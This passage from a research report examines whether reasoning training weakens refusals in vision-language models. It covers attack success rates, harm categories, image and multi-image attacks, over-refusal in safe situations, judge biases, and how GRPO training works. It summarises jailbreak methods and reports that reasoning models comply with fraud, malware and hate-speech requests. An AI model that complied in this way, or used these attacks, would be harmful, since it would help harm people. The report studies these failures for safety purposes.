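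The same results show large differences between generations and versions of a single family. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base model of R1-Onevision, had an attack success rate of 59.48%, while Qwen3-VL-8B had 19.84%. This gap of almost 40 points is larger than any average loss in the seven-pair table. Yet the commercial Qwen3-VL-Plus, also from the newer generation, had a rate of 62.02%. Adding the losses measured in pairs from 2024 and 2025 to a newer base model's score is therefore not a reliable way to predict how safe its reasoning version will be. A safer base model has more refusals to lose, as Llama 3.2 Vision did, but its developers may also have trained those refusals in a way that better survives further training.

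## Which requests and inputs show the regression?

The regression is largest on requests that the base models usually refused, mostly plain requests for help with crime, fraud, malware or hate speech. Most base models already gave harmful responses under image attack, and reasoning training changed those results much less. Results are mixed on safety-awareness tests, in which the model has to notice a danger for itself, and some reasoning models do better than their base models.

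### Plain requests and image attacks

On MM-SafetyBench, Fang and colleagues gave R1-Onevision's responses to plain requests a mean harm rating of 3.62, up from 1.52 for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL. Under image attack, the mean rose only from 3.60 to 4.24. R1-Onevision's responses to plain requests were therefore about as harmful as its base model's responses under attack. R1-Onevision often complied with direct requests for harmful text that users would usually have had to disguise for Qwen2.5-VL.

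Across the five pairs in that study, the mean rating on MM-SafetyBench also rose more for plain requests (from 1.63 to 3.11) than for image attacks (from 3.49 to 3.90).

An image attack changes both where the harmful words appear and how the request is worded. In examples that Lou and colleagues print from MM-SafetyBench, the text is an instruction to list the steps of an activity named at the bottom of the picture. A plain request states the harmful question outright. The difference between scores on the two kinds of request therefore combines the effect of the image with the effect of the new wording.

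Wang and colleagues separated these effects in their August 2026 test of 16 models. They gave each model the same instructions twice, once as typed text and once drawn in an image. The typed version succeeded 50.70% of the time and the drawn version 40.59%. Models sometimes misread the drawn text, but when misunderstood requests were excluded, the rates were still 50.89% and 42.34%.

Switching between typed and drawn text changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attack success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, while switching among six wordings of the request, such as a story or an academic analysis, changed it by up to 90.8 points. Much of the jump in Qwen2.5-VL's harm rating under image attack may therefore come from the disguised wording rather than the picture. The typed requests in this test were already disguised, so they do not show how the 16 models respond to plain requests.

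The content of an image can still matter. Wang and colleagues found that adding an image of an authorization document raised the attack success rate by 12.96 points over no image, while adding a blank image raised it by 2.19 points.

### Results by harm category

The table gives harm ratings for each MM-SafetyBench category, averaged over Fang and colleagues' five pairs of base and reasoning models. Each cell shows the base models' mean rating, then the reasoning models', with the change in brackets. The changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

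| Category | Plain requests | Image attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.39 → 2.65 (+2.26) | 3.40 → 3.96 (+0.56) |
| Hate speech | 0.37 → 2.30 (+1.94) | 2.71 → 3.65 (+0.94) |
| Illegal activity | 0.08 → 1.96 (+1.89) | 2.63 → 3.88 (+1.25) |
| Malware | 1.15 → 2.99 (+1.84) | 3.81 → 3.95 (+0.14) |
| Physical harm | 1.38 → 3.15 (+1.78) | 3.61 → 4.20 (+0.59) |
| Privacy violation | 0.74 → 2.51 (+1.76) | 3.55 → 4.02 (+0.47) |
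| Pornography | 2.47 → 3.90 (+1.44) | 3.99 → 4.03 (+0.03) |
| Legal opinion | 2.60 → 3.55 (+0.95) | 3.15 → 3.41 (+0.26) |
| Health advice | 3.01 → 3.96 (+0.94) | 3.99 → 3.99 (+0.01) |
| Financial advice | 4.08 → 4.14 (+0.06) | 4.09 → 3.88 (−0.21) |

On plain requests, the rating rose by at least 1.4 points in seven categories, but by less than one point for legal, health and financial advice. The base models already answered many of these requests, and their mean rating for financial advice was above 4 before reasoning training, which left almost no room for that rating to rise.

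The plain requests from FigStep show a similar split. Ratings for the same seven categories rose by 1.05 to 2.39 points, while ratings for the three kinds of advice fell by about 0.1. The largest increase was for malware, not fraud, so the results support the division between advice and the other categories more strongly than they support any exact ranking.

On MM-SafetyBench, ratings under image attack increased most for illegal activity and hate speech, the two categories in which the base models had the lowest ratings. This is further evidence that the regression appears mainly on requests that the base model still refuses.

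Fang and colleagues single out illegal activity, where they report that reasoning models had an attack success rate 3.79 times as high as their base models on average. The 25-fold increase in the paper's abstract, which is quoted more often, describes only one pair of models. In this category, the rate was below 3% for Qwen2.5-VL and above 50% for R1-Onevision, so the multiple is large mainly because the base rate was close to zero.

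The mean rating for illegal activity rose from almost zero to nearly 2 on plain requests, while under image attack it started at 2.63 and rose by less than half. A single average therefore doesn't describe both kinds of input well, and the paper does not specify whether its 3.79-fold average covers plain requests, image attacks or both.

Fang and colleagues also call pornography the least affected category, but its harm rating on plain requests rose more than the rating for any of the three kinds of advice. They may have compared relative changes in attack success rates instead.

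A category's absolute score depends heavily on the test. In the ratings above, Qwen2.5-VL did best on illegal activity and very badly on financial advice. Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose attack success rate was highest for illegal goods and services (73.28%) and lowest for a category that includes unlicensed medical and legal advice (33.44%). They used disguised requests and counted a response as harmful only if it substantially helped with the harmful goal. Comparing a base model with its reasoning model on the same test is therefore more informative than calling a category safe or unsafe in general.

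### Replacing images with captions

The losses on plain requests show that a model can become less safe even when no image is involved. To examine the same issue, Lou and colleagues replaced the images in three tests with written descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger vision-language model, and retested four pairs.

Each cell below shows the reasoning model's score minus its base model's, in percentage points, first with images and then with captions. On MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K, a positive number means the reasoning model was less safe. On SIUO, where a higher score is better, a negative number means it was less safe.

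| Reasoning model | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | SIUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | +13.08 → +16.81 | +19.64 → +16.42 | −12.63 → −14.75 |
| LLaVA-CoT | +33.81 → +1.54 | +27.86 → −3.93 | −10.18 → +5.64 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | +13.75 → −1.85 | +11.43 → +10.35 | +10.93 → +4.34 |
| MM-Eureka | +0.48 → +1.67 | −3.21 → +1.07 | 0.00 → +3.59 |

For R1-Onevision, the regression remained on all three tests. On MM-SafetyBench, captions lowered the base model's attack success rate from 66.49% to 48.21% and R1-Onevision's from 79.57% to 65.02%, which was still about 17 points worse. R1-Onevision's loss of safety therefore cannot be mainly a failure to understand pictures, which is consistent with its poor results on plain requests.

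Without images, LLaVA-CoT's regression on MM-SafetyBench almost disappeared, mostly because its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision, became less safe. The base model's attack success rate rose from 38.45% to 58.52%, while LLaVA-CoT's fell from 72.26% to 60.06%. The base model changed even more on JailBreakV-28K, where it responded harmfully to 16 of the 280 requests when they came with images and to 124 when they came with captions.

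The base model's refusals seem to have depended partly on whether an image was present. The ratings by Fang and colleagues fit this explanation. On MM-SafetyBench, image attacks raised the ratings of the other three base models by 2.1 to 2.8 points compared with plain requests, but raised Llama 3.2 Vision's rating by only 0.29. Its rating for pornography was lower with an image than without one.

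If this explanation is correct, LLaVA-CoT lost a kind of caution that its base model showed mainly when given an image. The regression would be visual in the sense that it appears only with images, even if LLaVA-CoT interprets them as well as before.

Kimi-VL-Thinking fits neither pattern. Its regression disappeared on MM-SafetyBench, where captions made the base model less safe and the reasoning model safer, but it barely changed on JailBreakV-28K. Lou and colleagues conclude that captions helped most models apart from the Llama-based ones. But in their results, the base model Kimi-VL, like Llama 3.2 Vision, also did worse without images, with its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench rising by 9.82 points.

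A caption can also leave out an important detail, or state a danger that the model would otherwise have had to recognize from the image, so the test cannot measure exactly how much of any regression is visual. It does show that R1-Onevision's regression occurs even without an image.

### Requests spread across several images

The harm in some requests only becomes clear when the model combines several images. Chen, Lu and colleagues built 2,676 such requests, each with two to four images, in *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026). In one type, the images show the beginning and end of a harmful process, and the model has to describe what happened in between. In another, the text is a request to apply the same technique to a harmless subject and a harmful one.

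Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models and their base models. The attack success rate rose from 74.74% for Kimi-VL to 78.21% for a later release of Kimi-VL-Thinking, and from 81.43% for InternVL3-38B to 85.31% for Skywork-R1V3. Both increases are small, but the base models already failed on most requests, partly because the researchers had designed each request to draw a harmful response from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

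The responses that counted as safe help explain the increases. A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, sorted them into refusals with a correct explanation, refusals without one, misunderstandings and harmless evasions. Misunderstandings are responses that are safe only because the model did not understand the request.

Misunderstandings fell from 5.4% of all responses for Kimi-VL to 2.2% for Kimi-VL-Thinking. That drop of 3.2 percentage points is almost as large as the 3.5-point rise in the attack success rate. For the InternVL3 pair, misunderstandings fell by 1.5 points while the attack success rate rose by 3.9 points.

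Lost refusals can explain only a small part of either increase, since both kinds of refusal together fell from about 2% of responses in the base models to about 1% in the reasoning models. On these requests, a reasoning model may do more harm partly because it is better at working out what the user wants. This differs from the regression on plain requests, which the base models understood and refused.

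### Dangers that nobody points out

Better understanding should help on safety-awareness tests, where the user has no harmful aim but following the request could be dangerous. Lou and colleagues argue that long reasoning improves safety on these tests. Their results support this for Kimi-VL-Thinking, but not for reasoning models in general.

On SIUO, where the image and the text are harmless apart but risky together, Kimi-VL-Thinking scored 35.93%, compared with 25.00% for its base model. R1-Onevision scored 17.31%, down from 29.94% for its base model, and LLaVA-CoT fell by 10.18 points. Across all seven pairs, scores fell by an average of 2.50 points. SIUO has only 167 items, so a change of 9 or 10 points is close to what chance could produce.

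Lou and colleagues write that MM-Eureka and LMM-R1 also scored higher than their base models on safety awareness. Their results table does not show this for MM-Eureka, which scored the same as its base model on SIUO (28.14%) and slightly lower on MSSBench (50.59%, down from 50.84%). LMM-R1 gained 0.67 points on MSSBench but lost 2.99 on SIUO.

Overall scores on MSSBench rose by an average of only 0.13 points across the seven pairs. This average hides larger changes, because a model that becomes more cautious in both safe and dangerous situations can keep the same overall score. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for the base model, then for the reasoning model.

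| Reasoning model | Chat, safe situation | Chat, dangerous situation | Robot instructions, dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaV-o1 | 85.62 → 59.33 | 22.07 → 47.00 | 10.53 → 0.00 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 85.62 → 94.33 | 22.07 → 12.33 | 10.53 → 0.00 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 85.62 → 81.33 | 22.07 → 35.00 | 10.53 → 2.63 |
| LMM-R1 | 83.67 → 83.00 | 31.00 → 33.00 | 35.53 → 26.32 |
| R1-Onevision | 93.33 → 86.60 | 10.67 → 15.12 | 2.63 → 7.46 |
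| MM-Eureka | 92.00 → 90.67 | 11.33 → 11.67 | 1.32 → 2.63 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 91.67 → 83.33 | 8.67 → 23.67 | 1.43 → 0.00 |

In chats about dangerous situations, six of the seven reasoning models recognised the risk more often than their base models. The same six did worse when the situation was safe, where human annotators marked unnecessary refusals as errors. LlamaV-o1 gained about 25 points in dangerous situations and lost about 26 in safe ones, so it became more cautious without getting better at telling the two apart. Kimi-VL-Thinking gained 15 points and lost 8, a modest but real improvement.

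LLaVA-CoT was the exception, as it helped more often in safe chats and recognised fewer dangers in unsafe ones. These results, together with its safety losses under image attack, suggest a general shift towards doing what the user asks.

The gains in chat did not carry over to robot instructions. Five of the seven reasoning models recognised fewer dangers than their base models, although some of the differences were only one or two responses. Llama 3.2 Vision recognised about one danger in ten, and two of the three reasoning models trained from it recognised none.

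Kimi-VL-Thinking complied with more harmful requests than its base model on all three attack tests, but it identified more dangers on SIUO and in the MSSBench chats. Recognizing a risky situation and refusing a harmful request are different skills, and reasoning training can improve one while weakening the other.

*Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), which introduced MSSBench, reports that every model tested did better when it reasoned explicitly about safety, mainly because it recognised more unsafe situations. But the training behind most of the reasoning models above focused on maths, charts and science, so their traces may not consider safety at all.

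*DeepSight* likewise concludes, from its unpaired comparison, that reasoning models catch requests whose harm is split between the picture and the text.

### Everyday conversations

A more recent test, *DailySafe*, includes both the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) wrote 195 conversations in which a user carries out an ordinary task over three or four messages, with photographs along the way. The user never intends harm, but an earlier step makes a later one dangerous. In one case, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later asks about preparing tomatoes on it, without saying it has been washed.

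A model passes a case only if it deals with the danger at the right time, with more than a general warning, and gives no unsafe advice in any response. Averaged over three runs, the Thinking version passed 6.15% of the 195 conversations (12) and the Instruct version passed 2.91% (five or six). The Thinking version also gave useful help more often, in 8.38% of conversations compared with 3.93%.

This small difference is weak evidence that reasoning helps. The judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, disagreed with human reviewers on about one in ten of the safety decisions they checked, a larger share than the gap between the two versions. The Thinking version's errors were also basic. In the chicken example, it assumed the board was clean because it looked empty.

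Difficulty reading the photographs does not fully explain these scores. When Deng and colleagues replaced the images with human-written descriptions, 14 of the 16 models they tested became safer, but both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B stayed below 10%. Some current systems can do the task, with Claude Opus 5.5 passing 92.65% of cases and GPT-6 Sol 92.48%.

Qwen3-VL-8B shows no regression, but the test could hardly have detected one. The Instruct version failed about 97% of the conversations, so a Thinking version that failed all of them would have scored only about 3 points lower.

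## Could the way the models were tested produce the gap?

A reasoning model and its base model produce different kinds of output, and the safety studies did not always test the two in the same way, so part of the measured gap could come from the testing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each estimate must be accurate. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another in a medical trial, a problem that adding more patients would not fix.

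### Different prompts for the two models

Fang and colleagues gave their reasoning models a prompt template that required them to separate thinking from answer. They assessed the base models on their ordinary output. The two groups therefore differed in their instructions as well as training.

The template probably widens the gap, because refusals usually come at the very start of a response and the template makes the model start with reasoning instead. It could also narrow the gap if reasoning first helps the model identify harmful requests.

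The HADES study described earlier, *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, gives a rough idea of how much the format can matter. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) forced reasoning models to start with an empty trace and go straight to the answer. The average attack success rate fell from 44.01% to 31.09% with no change to the models' weights. Some of that 13-point drop may come from the scoring, because the study counts harmful text in the trace and an empty trace contains none.

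Fang and colleagues' comparison lacks a control in which the base models get the same template as the reasoning models. They distinguish models trained to reason from ordinary models that a user tells to think step by step, but they report no results for their base models under such an instruction. This problem affects the seven-pair study by Lou and colleagues less on FigStep, where a fixed sentence accompanies every image. On that test, LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate was still 29 points higher than its base model's.

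### More text in which to fail

A judge that reads the trace as well as the answer has more text in which to find harm from a reasoning model, which should also widen the gap. In Fang and colleagues' study, the gap was 31.30 points overall and still 25.89 points when only answers counted. But the answer-only average may leave out the two Mulberry models without separate answer scores, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of how much the trace adds.

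Harm ratings for the three models with separate scores are more useful. The table gives each model's average rating on plain requests, with the ten categories weighted equally.

| Reasoning model | MM-SafetyBench, answer alone | MM-SafetyBench, trace and answer | FigStep, answer alone | FigStep, trace and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 3.87 | 3.62 | 3.84 | 3.49 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | 3.04 | 3.21 | 2.74 | 2.72 |
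| Mulberry-Qwen | 3.22 | 3.33 | 3.28 | 3.22 |

Including the trace lowered the rating in four of the six comparisons. The refusal-phrase rule may explain this, because an apology in the trace could cancel out a harmful answer when the two are rated together.

Lou and colleagues' FigStep results count only the answers. The same appears to be true of MM-SafetyBench, where Kimi-VL-Thinking's published rate of 61.49% equals the share of its responses with an unsafe answer.

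Counting harmful traces would have made some of the gaps in that study much larger. On MM-SafetyBench, another 25.83% of Kimi-VL-Thinking's responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer. Counting these as successful attacks would raise its attack success rate to 87.32% and nearly triple its gap from the base model, from 13.75 points to 39.58. However, the regressions in the seven-pair study do not depend on this scoring choice.

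### Three chances to fail

Under Ghosal and colleagues' three-response rule, a model that responds harmfully 20% of the time would get an attack success rate of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, if the responses were independent.

The rule changes the gap between models as well as their individual rates. If a base model responds harmfully 5% of the time and its reasoning model 20%, the gap grows from 15 points to about 35. If the rates are 60% and 70%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 4. The rule widens small differences when the rate for a single response is below about 42% and narrows them above that.

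Counting a request as a failure if the model complies on any of several attempts can even create a gap between models that are equally harmful on average. Suppose one model always complies with the same 20% of requests and never with the others, while a second has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. Both would score 20% with one attempt per request. With three attempts, the first would still score 20%, but the second would score about 49%.

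Sampling settings affect how much a model varies in this way. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The average success rate for a single attempt changed little except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. A base model and a reasoning model run at different temperatures could therefore differ under the three-response rule for reasons unrelated to training.

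The rule affects the HADES gap between R1-Onevision and Qwen2.5-VL, but not the results of the two main studies. Fang and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts, and Lou and colleagues report the percentage of instances that produced harmful output.

### Errors by the judge

A judge that makes the same errors on both models makes the gap look smaller. Suppose it flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. For a model whose true rate of harmful responses is p, the measured rate is

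f + (s − f) · p

The measured gap is then (s − f) times the true gap. Because s − f cannot exceed 1, a judge with the same error rates on both models cannot create or enlarge a gap. A judge could do so if it flagged harmless responses from reasoning models more often, perhaps because it mistakes long, detailed text for harmful text.

Such a bias would have to be very large to explain the biggest gaps. If the base rate were 28.22%, the average in the five-pair study, and reasoning training changed nothing, the judge would have to wrongly flag 36% of the reasoning models' harmless answers, while making no mistakes on the base models, to produce a 25.89-point rise. Small gaps are much easier to explain this way. LMM-R1's rise of 1.97 points on MM-SafetyBench would need extra false alarms on only about 6% of its harmless answers.

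Response length alone seems to have little effect on judges' safety verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judge models, including GPT-4o-mini, the main judge in both studies. They showed each judge a response and a longer rewording with the same meaning, and asked which was safer. GPT-4o-mini preferred the shorter version by a net 9 percentage points. When they compared two models and lengthened all of one model's responses, that model's win rate changed by only about one point.

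*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also found only a weak link between refusal length and judged harm. Its refusals ranged from 6 to 95 words, and the correlation was 0.208, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation in the scores. The study did not vary length independently, and refusals are much shorter than most reasoning traces.

Apologies had a far larger effect. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put an apology in front of an otherwise identical response, GPT-4o-mini preferred the apologetic version by a net 76 points. In the comparison between two models, adding apologies shifted the win rate by 12 points.

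The five-pair study's refusal-phrase rule has the same bias. If base models apologise and then give harmful instructions more often than reasoning models do, the rule overstates how safe the base models are and widens the measured gap. Fang and colleagues do not report how often models do this, but a person could estimate it by reading a sample of the responses rated 0.

Extra detail is harder to test than extra length because detailed instructions can actually be more harmful. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measured a related bias toward more informative answers in judges that choose the better of two answers about an image. The judges were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was wrong in half of them. The study tested correctness, not safety, but a judge with the same bias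 could rate a long list of useless steps as more harmful than it is.

Judges can also rate a response as harmful when it only promises harmful content. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested responses that open with a line such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" and then stop. Under one judging prompt, these responses received an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, even though the prompt includes an explicit instruction to treat them as harmless. Judges could similarly overrate the harm in a reasoning trace that restates the request and plans an answer, which is another reason to prefer scores for answers alone.

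Neither main study reports a human check of its harm ratings or attack success rates, and Lou and colleagues list their reliance on model judges as a limitation. Studies of other outputs suggest where the errors are likely to be:

- Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found model judges unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better on overt harm such as violence. The regression on plain requests is largest for fraud, hate speech and illegal activity and almost absent for financial advice, so the least reliable ratings contribute little to it.
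- Llama Guard 3 Vision, the judge for JailBreakV-28K in the seven-pair study, averaged about 73% in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) on a measure that combines missed harms with false alarms. The test used responses with reasoning traces, and the best model scored 93%.
- *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Gemini with human raters and concluded that neither could replace them. GPT-4o scored GPT-5, from its own family, 0.85 points higher than people did. If GPT-4o-mini also favours text in its family's style, it may be too lenient with LLaVA-CoT, which learned from GPT-4o's responses, and the true regression would be larger.

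Some evidence also suggests that the judge does not simply penalise the reasoning format. After Lou and colleagues retrained R1-Onevision on examples of safe reasoning, the model still wrote reasoning traces, but its attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 79.57% to 21.79% under the same judge.

### How much could be chance

The standard error of a rate is the typical size of its random error, and for n independent requests it is

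√( p · (1 − p) / n )

On FigStep's 500 requests, the attack success rate was 71.4% for MM-Eureka's base model and 72.2% for MM-Eureka, each with a standard error of about 2.0 percentage points. If the two samples were independent, the rise of 0.80 points would have a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% interval from about −4.8 to +6.4. The result is compatible with no change, a modest improvement or a modest regression in safety.

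The published totals show only that four more responses changed from safe to harmful than changed back. An analysis of the individual responses would count the changes in each direction, but the difference would not be statistically convincing whatever those counts were. Even in the strongest case, where only four responses changed and all became harmful, chance alone would move all four in the same direction about one time in eight.

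SIUO has 167 items, so MM-Eureka's score of 28.14% has a standard error of 3.5 points. Kimi-VL-Thinking's gain of 10.93 points on the same test has an interval from about 1 to 21 points, so it only just exceeds what chance could produce.

Missing responses add to the uncertainty. R1-Onevision's SIUO score of 17.31% cannot come from 167 scored items. The largest number of scored items that fits is 156, with 27 safe responses. If the 11 missing responses were all safe, the fall from the base model would be 7.2 points instead of 12.63.

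These calculations also leave out the variation between repeated runs. Ghosal and colleagues report two attack success rates for R1-Onevision on HADES without a defence, 69.07% and 70.67%. Between the two measurements, they changed only the safety model used by their defence. That should not affect an undefended model, so the 1.6-point difference is probably noise.

More test questions would not reduce the uncertainty about how far the result applies to other models. For the five base models in the seven-pair study, the average changes range from −0.6 to 18.1 points. Treating the five as a random sample of base models gives a 95% interval for the mean change of about −0.3 to +18 points. This calculation is crude because nobody chose the models at random, but it shows that the evidence for a regression in LLaVA-CoT or R1-Onevision is much stronger than the evidence for a typical loss across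 all reasoning training.

### What released models cannot show

The developers of each reasoning model changed the training data, the length of training and the output format all at once, so even with a perfect measurement of the gap, we could not tell which change caused it.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from reinforcement learning that prioritizes correct answers over safety. But two of their six models, LLaVA-CoT and LlamaV-o1, were trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Separating the possible causes requires controlled training experiments.

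*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025), a study of text-only models, shows how much the result can depend on the choice of model pairs and attacks. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, using 35 sets of attack prompts and separately scoring three responses to each prompt. The reasoning models were slightly safer, with an average attack success rate of 42.51%, compared with 45.53% for the non-reasoning models.

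The small difference in the average conceals large differences by type of attack. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Attack type | Prompt sets | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks (software refines the prompt over several rounds) | 1 | 30.8 | 63.0 | +32.1 |
| Suffix added to the prompt | 1 | 7.7 | 29.9 | +22.2 |
| "Do Anything Now" role-play | 17 | 37.6 | 41.5 | +3.9 |
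| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4 | 53.2 | +3.8 |
| Instructions to override earlier ones | 6 | 67.4 | 58.2 | −9.2 |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4 | 65.5 | −18.9 |
| Malicious code for web pages | 4 | 33.1 | 4.4 | −28.7 |

Which group of models appears safer depends on how the attacks are weighted. If each of the seven types counts equally, the reasoning models are slightly less safe, at 45.1% compared with 44.4%. The largest increase, for tree-of-attacks, is also based on few attempts. Each model's rate for that attack is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests about 27 attempts per model.

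The pairs are also loosely matched. The Llama comparison is between a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 49-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. In the Qwen family, the non-reasoning model specializes in writing code, which may be one reason it produced malware for 88.6% of requests. The DeepSeek-V3 version that Krishna and colleagues link to came out after DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot be the model that R1 was trained from.

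These results count against a general rule that reasoning models are less safe. They don't contradict the regressions in vision-language models, because the models and attacks were different and no images were involved. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models did better on malware requests because they had better safety training. The open vision-language models above mostly came from research groups that trained for maths and science, so the two sets of results may differ because of how the models were trained rather than because of reasoning itself.

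### A test that would remove these doubts

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one base model on the same questions for the same number of steps, teaching one to write out its reasoning and the other to give only the final answer. If the reasoning copy became less safe than the answer-only copy, the reasoning examples would account for the difference. A drop in safety shared by both copies would point to further training in general. Repeating the experiment with several base models, and several training runs for each, would show how far the result generalises.

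The researchers would test all three models, including the original, at the same temperature, with and without the reasoning template. They would report average scores over several responses to each request, separately for traces and answers. They would also publish the score for every request so others could count the individual changes.

Human raters would check a sample of responses from each model without knowing which model wrote them. *EviSafe* (2026), a safety test for vision-language models, ran this kind of blinded check on 200 records and found that people agreed with the judge on 92.5% of its decisions about the models' ordinary responses. For a paired comparison, the agreement rate for each model would matter more than the overall rate, because the judge's errors can create a false gap only if they differ between the models.

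Even without such an experiment, the large regressions in final answers are hard to attribute to the way the models were tested. LLaVA-CoT's rise of 33.81 points on MM-SafetyBench does not depend on harmful traces or repeated attempts, and it is far too large to be chance. For judge error alone to explain it, the judge would have to wrongly flag more than half of the model's harmless answers. The changes in LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka are small enough that chance or judge error could explain them. In the five-pair study, the unequal prompts and the refusal-phrase rule make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but R1-Onevision also did worse than its base model in the seven-pair study, which used different scoring rules.

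## Does rewarding only correct answers weaken refusals?

Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards gives a model credit for correct answers and none for refusing a harmful request. One proposed cause of the regression is that refusals weaken because the reward does not reinforce them. Ghosal and colleagues trace the vulnerability to "RL objectives that prioritize task accuracy over safety constraints". They argue that rewarding task performance also encourages longer, more structured reasoning, which can lead a model to depart from its base model's safe behaviour.

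They did not train models to test this, and their results include an unsafe model that was never trained with rewards. LlamaV-o1 was trained only by supervised fine-tuning, yet its attack success rate on HADES (66.8%) was almost the same as that of OpenVLThinker (66.7%), which they classify as trained with reinforcement learning.

Rewarding only correct answers can explain at most some of the regressions. It could weaken refusals directly, if training favours compliance over refusal, or indirectly, if learning maths changes weights that the model also uses to refuse.

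### How group relative policy optimization works

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later models. Meng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Eureka*, describe how they used it to train the Qwen-based versions of that model. Their main training set has 15,616 fill-in-the-blank maths problems, mostly from middle and high school. Training repeats four steps:

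1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. Meng and colleagues used eight.
2. A program scores each response, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for the required format.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group to get the response's advantage.
4. An update makes the text of responses with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

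The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes four responses to a geometry problem. Their average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.65.

| Response | Answer | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | 1.5 | +0.96 |
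| 2 | Correct | Correct | 1.5 | +0.96 |
| 3 | Wrong | Correct | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Wrong | Missing | 0 | −1.35 |

The update makes the first two responses more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had earned 1.5, none would have been better than average, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Meng and colleagues therefore drop questions whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong.

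The algorithm also limits how far one update can go. For each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. Leaving aside a penalty described below, training maximizes the average over all tokens of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip keeps ρ within a small distance ε of 1. Once a token in a successful response has become more likely by the fraction ε, making it still more likely brings no further gain.

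None of these steps involves a harmful request, so the algorithm can neither reward nor punish the model for refusing one. Two models that solve the same problems earn the same reward, even if one refuses every request for malware and the other refuses none.

If the model refused a maths problem by mistake, however, the refusal would lack a correct answer and probably the required format, so it would score 0, like response 4. Training would then directly discourage the model from apologizing. Such mistakes are presumably rare on school maths, so this effect is probably weak.

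### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives response y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The sum covers all possible responses. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the model being trained often gives responses that the starting model would rarely give. Training maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

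LMM-R1 kept the penalty in its training objective, although it used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), instead of GRPO. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the average reward across a group of responses to the same prompt.

In MM-Eureka, Meng and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty in the first stage, then added one with a small β of 0.001 in the second. They added it to keep training stable, because without it the model's accuracy reward was prone to collapsing suddenly to almost zero. Their main list of settings gives no β for the 7-billion-parameter model.

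Even a strong penalty may not protect refusals, because training measures the model's divergence from the original model only on responses to the training questions. A model could completely change how it responds to requests for malware without incurring any penalty, as long as its maths responses stayed close to the original model's.

### The case that the reward is harmless

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without making a model less safe. It supports this with a theorem and experiments on text-only models.

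The theorem treats a response as the result of two steps. The model first chooses a path, such as refusing or complying, and then writes the words. For a given prompt, each path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is then a model that chooses each path with probability

p*(r) = p₀(r) · exp( g(r) / β ) / Z

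where p₀(r) is the path's probability in the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each path's original probability by a weight, exp(g(r)/β), that is larger for paths more likely to succeed. It cannot create a path that the starting model would never take.

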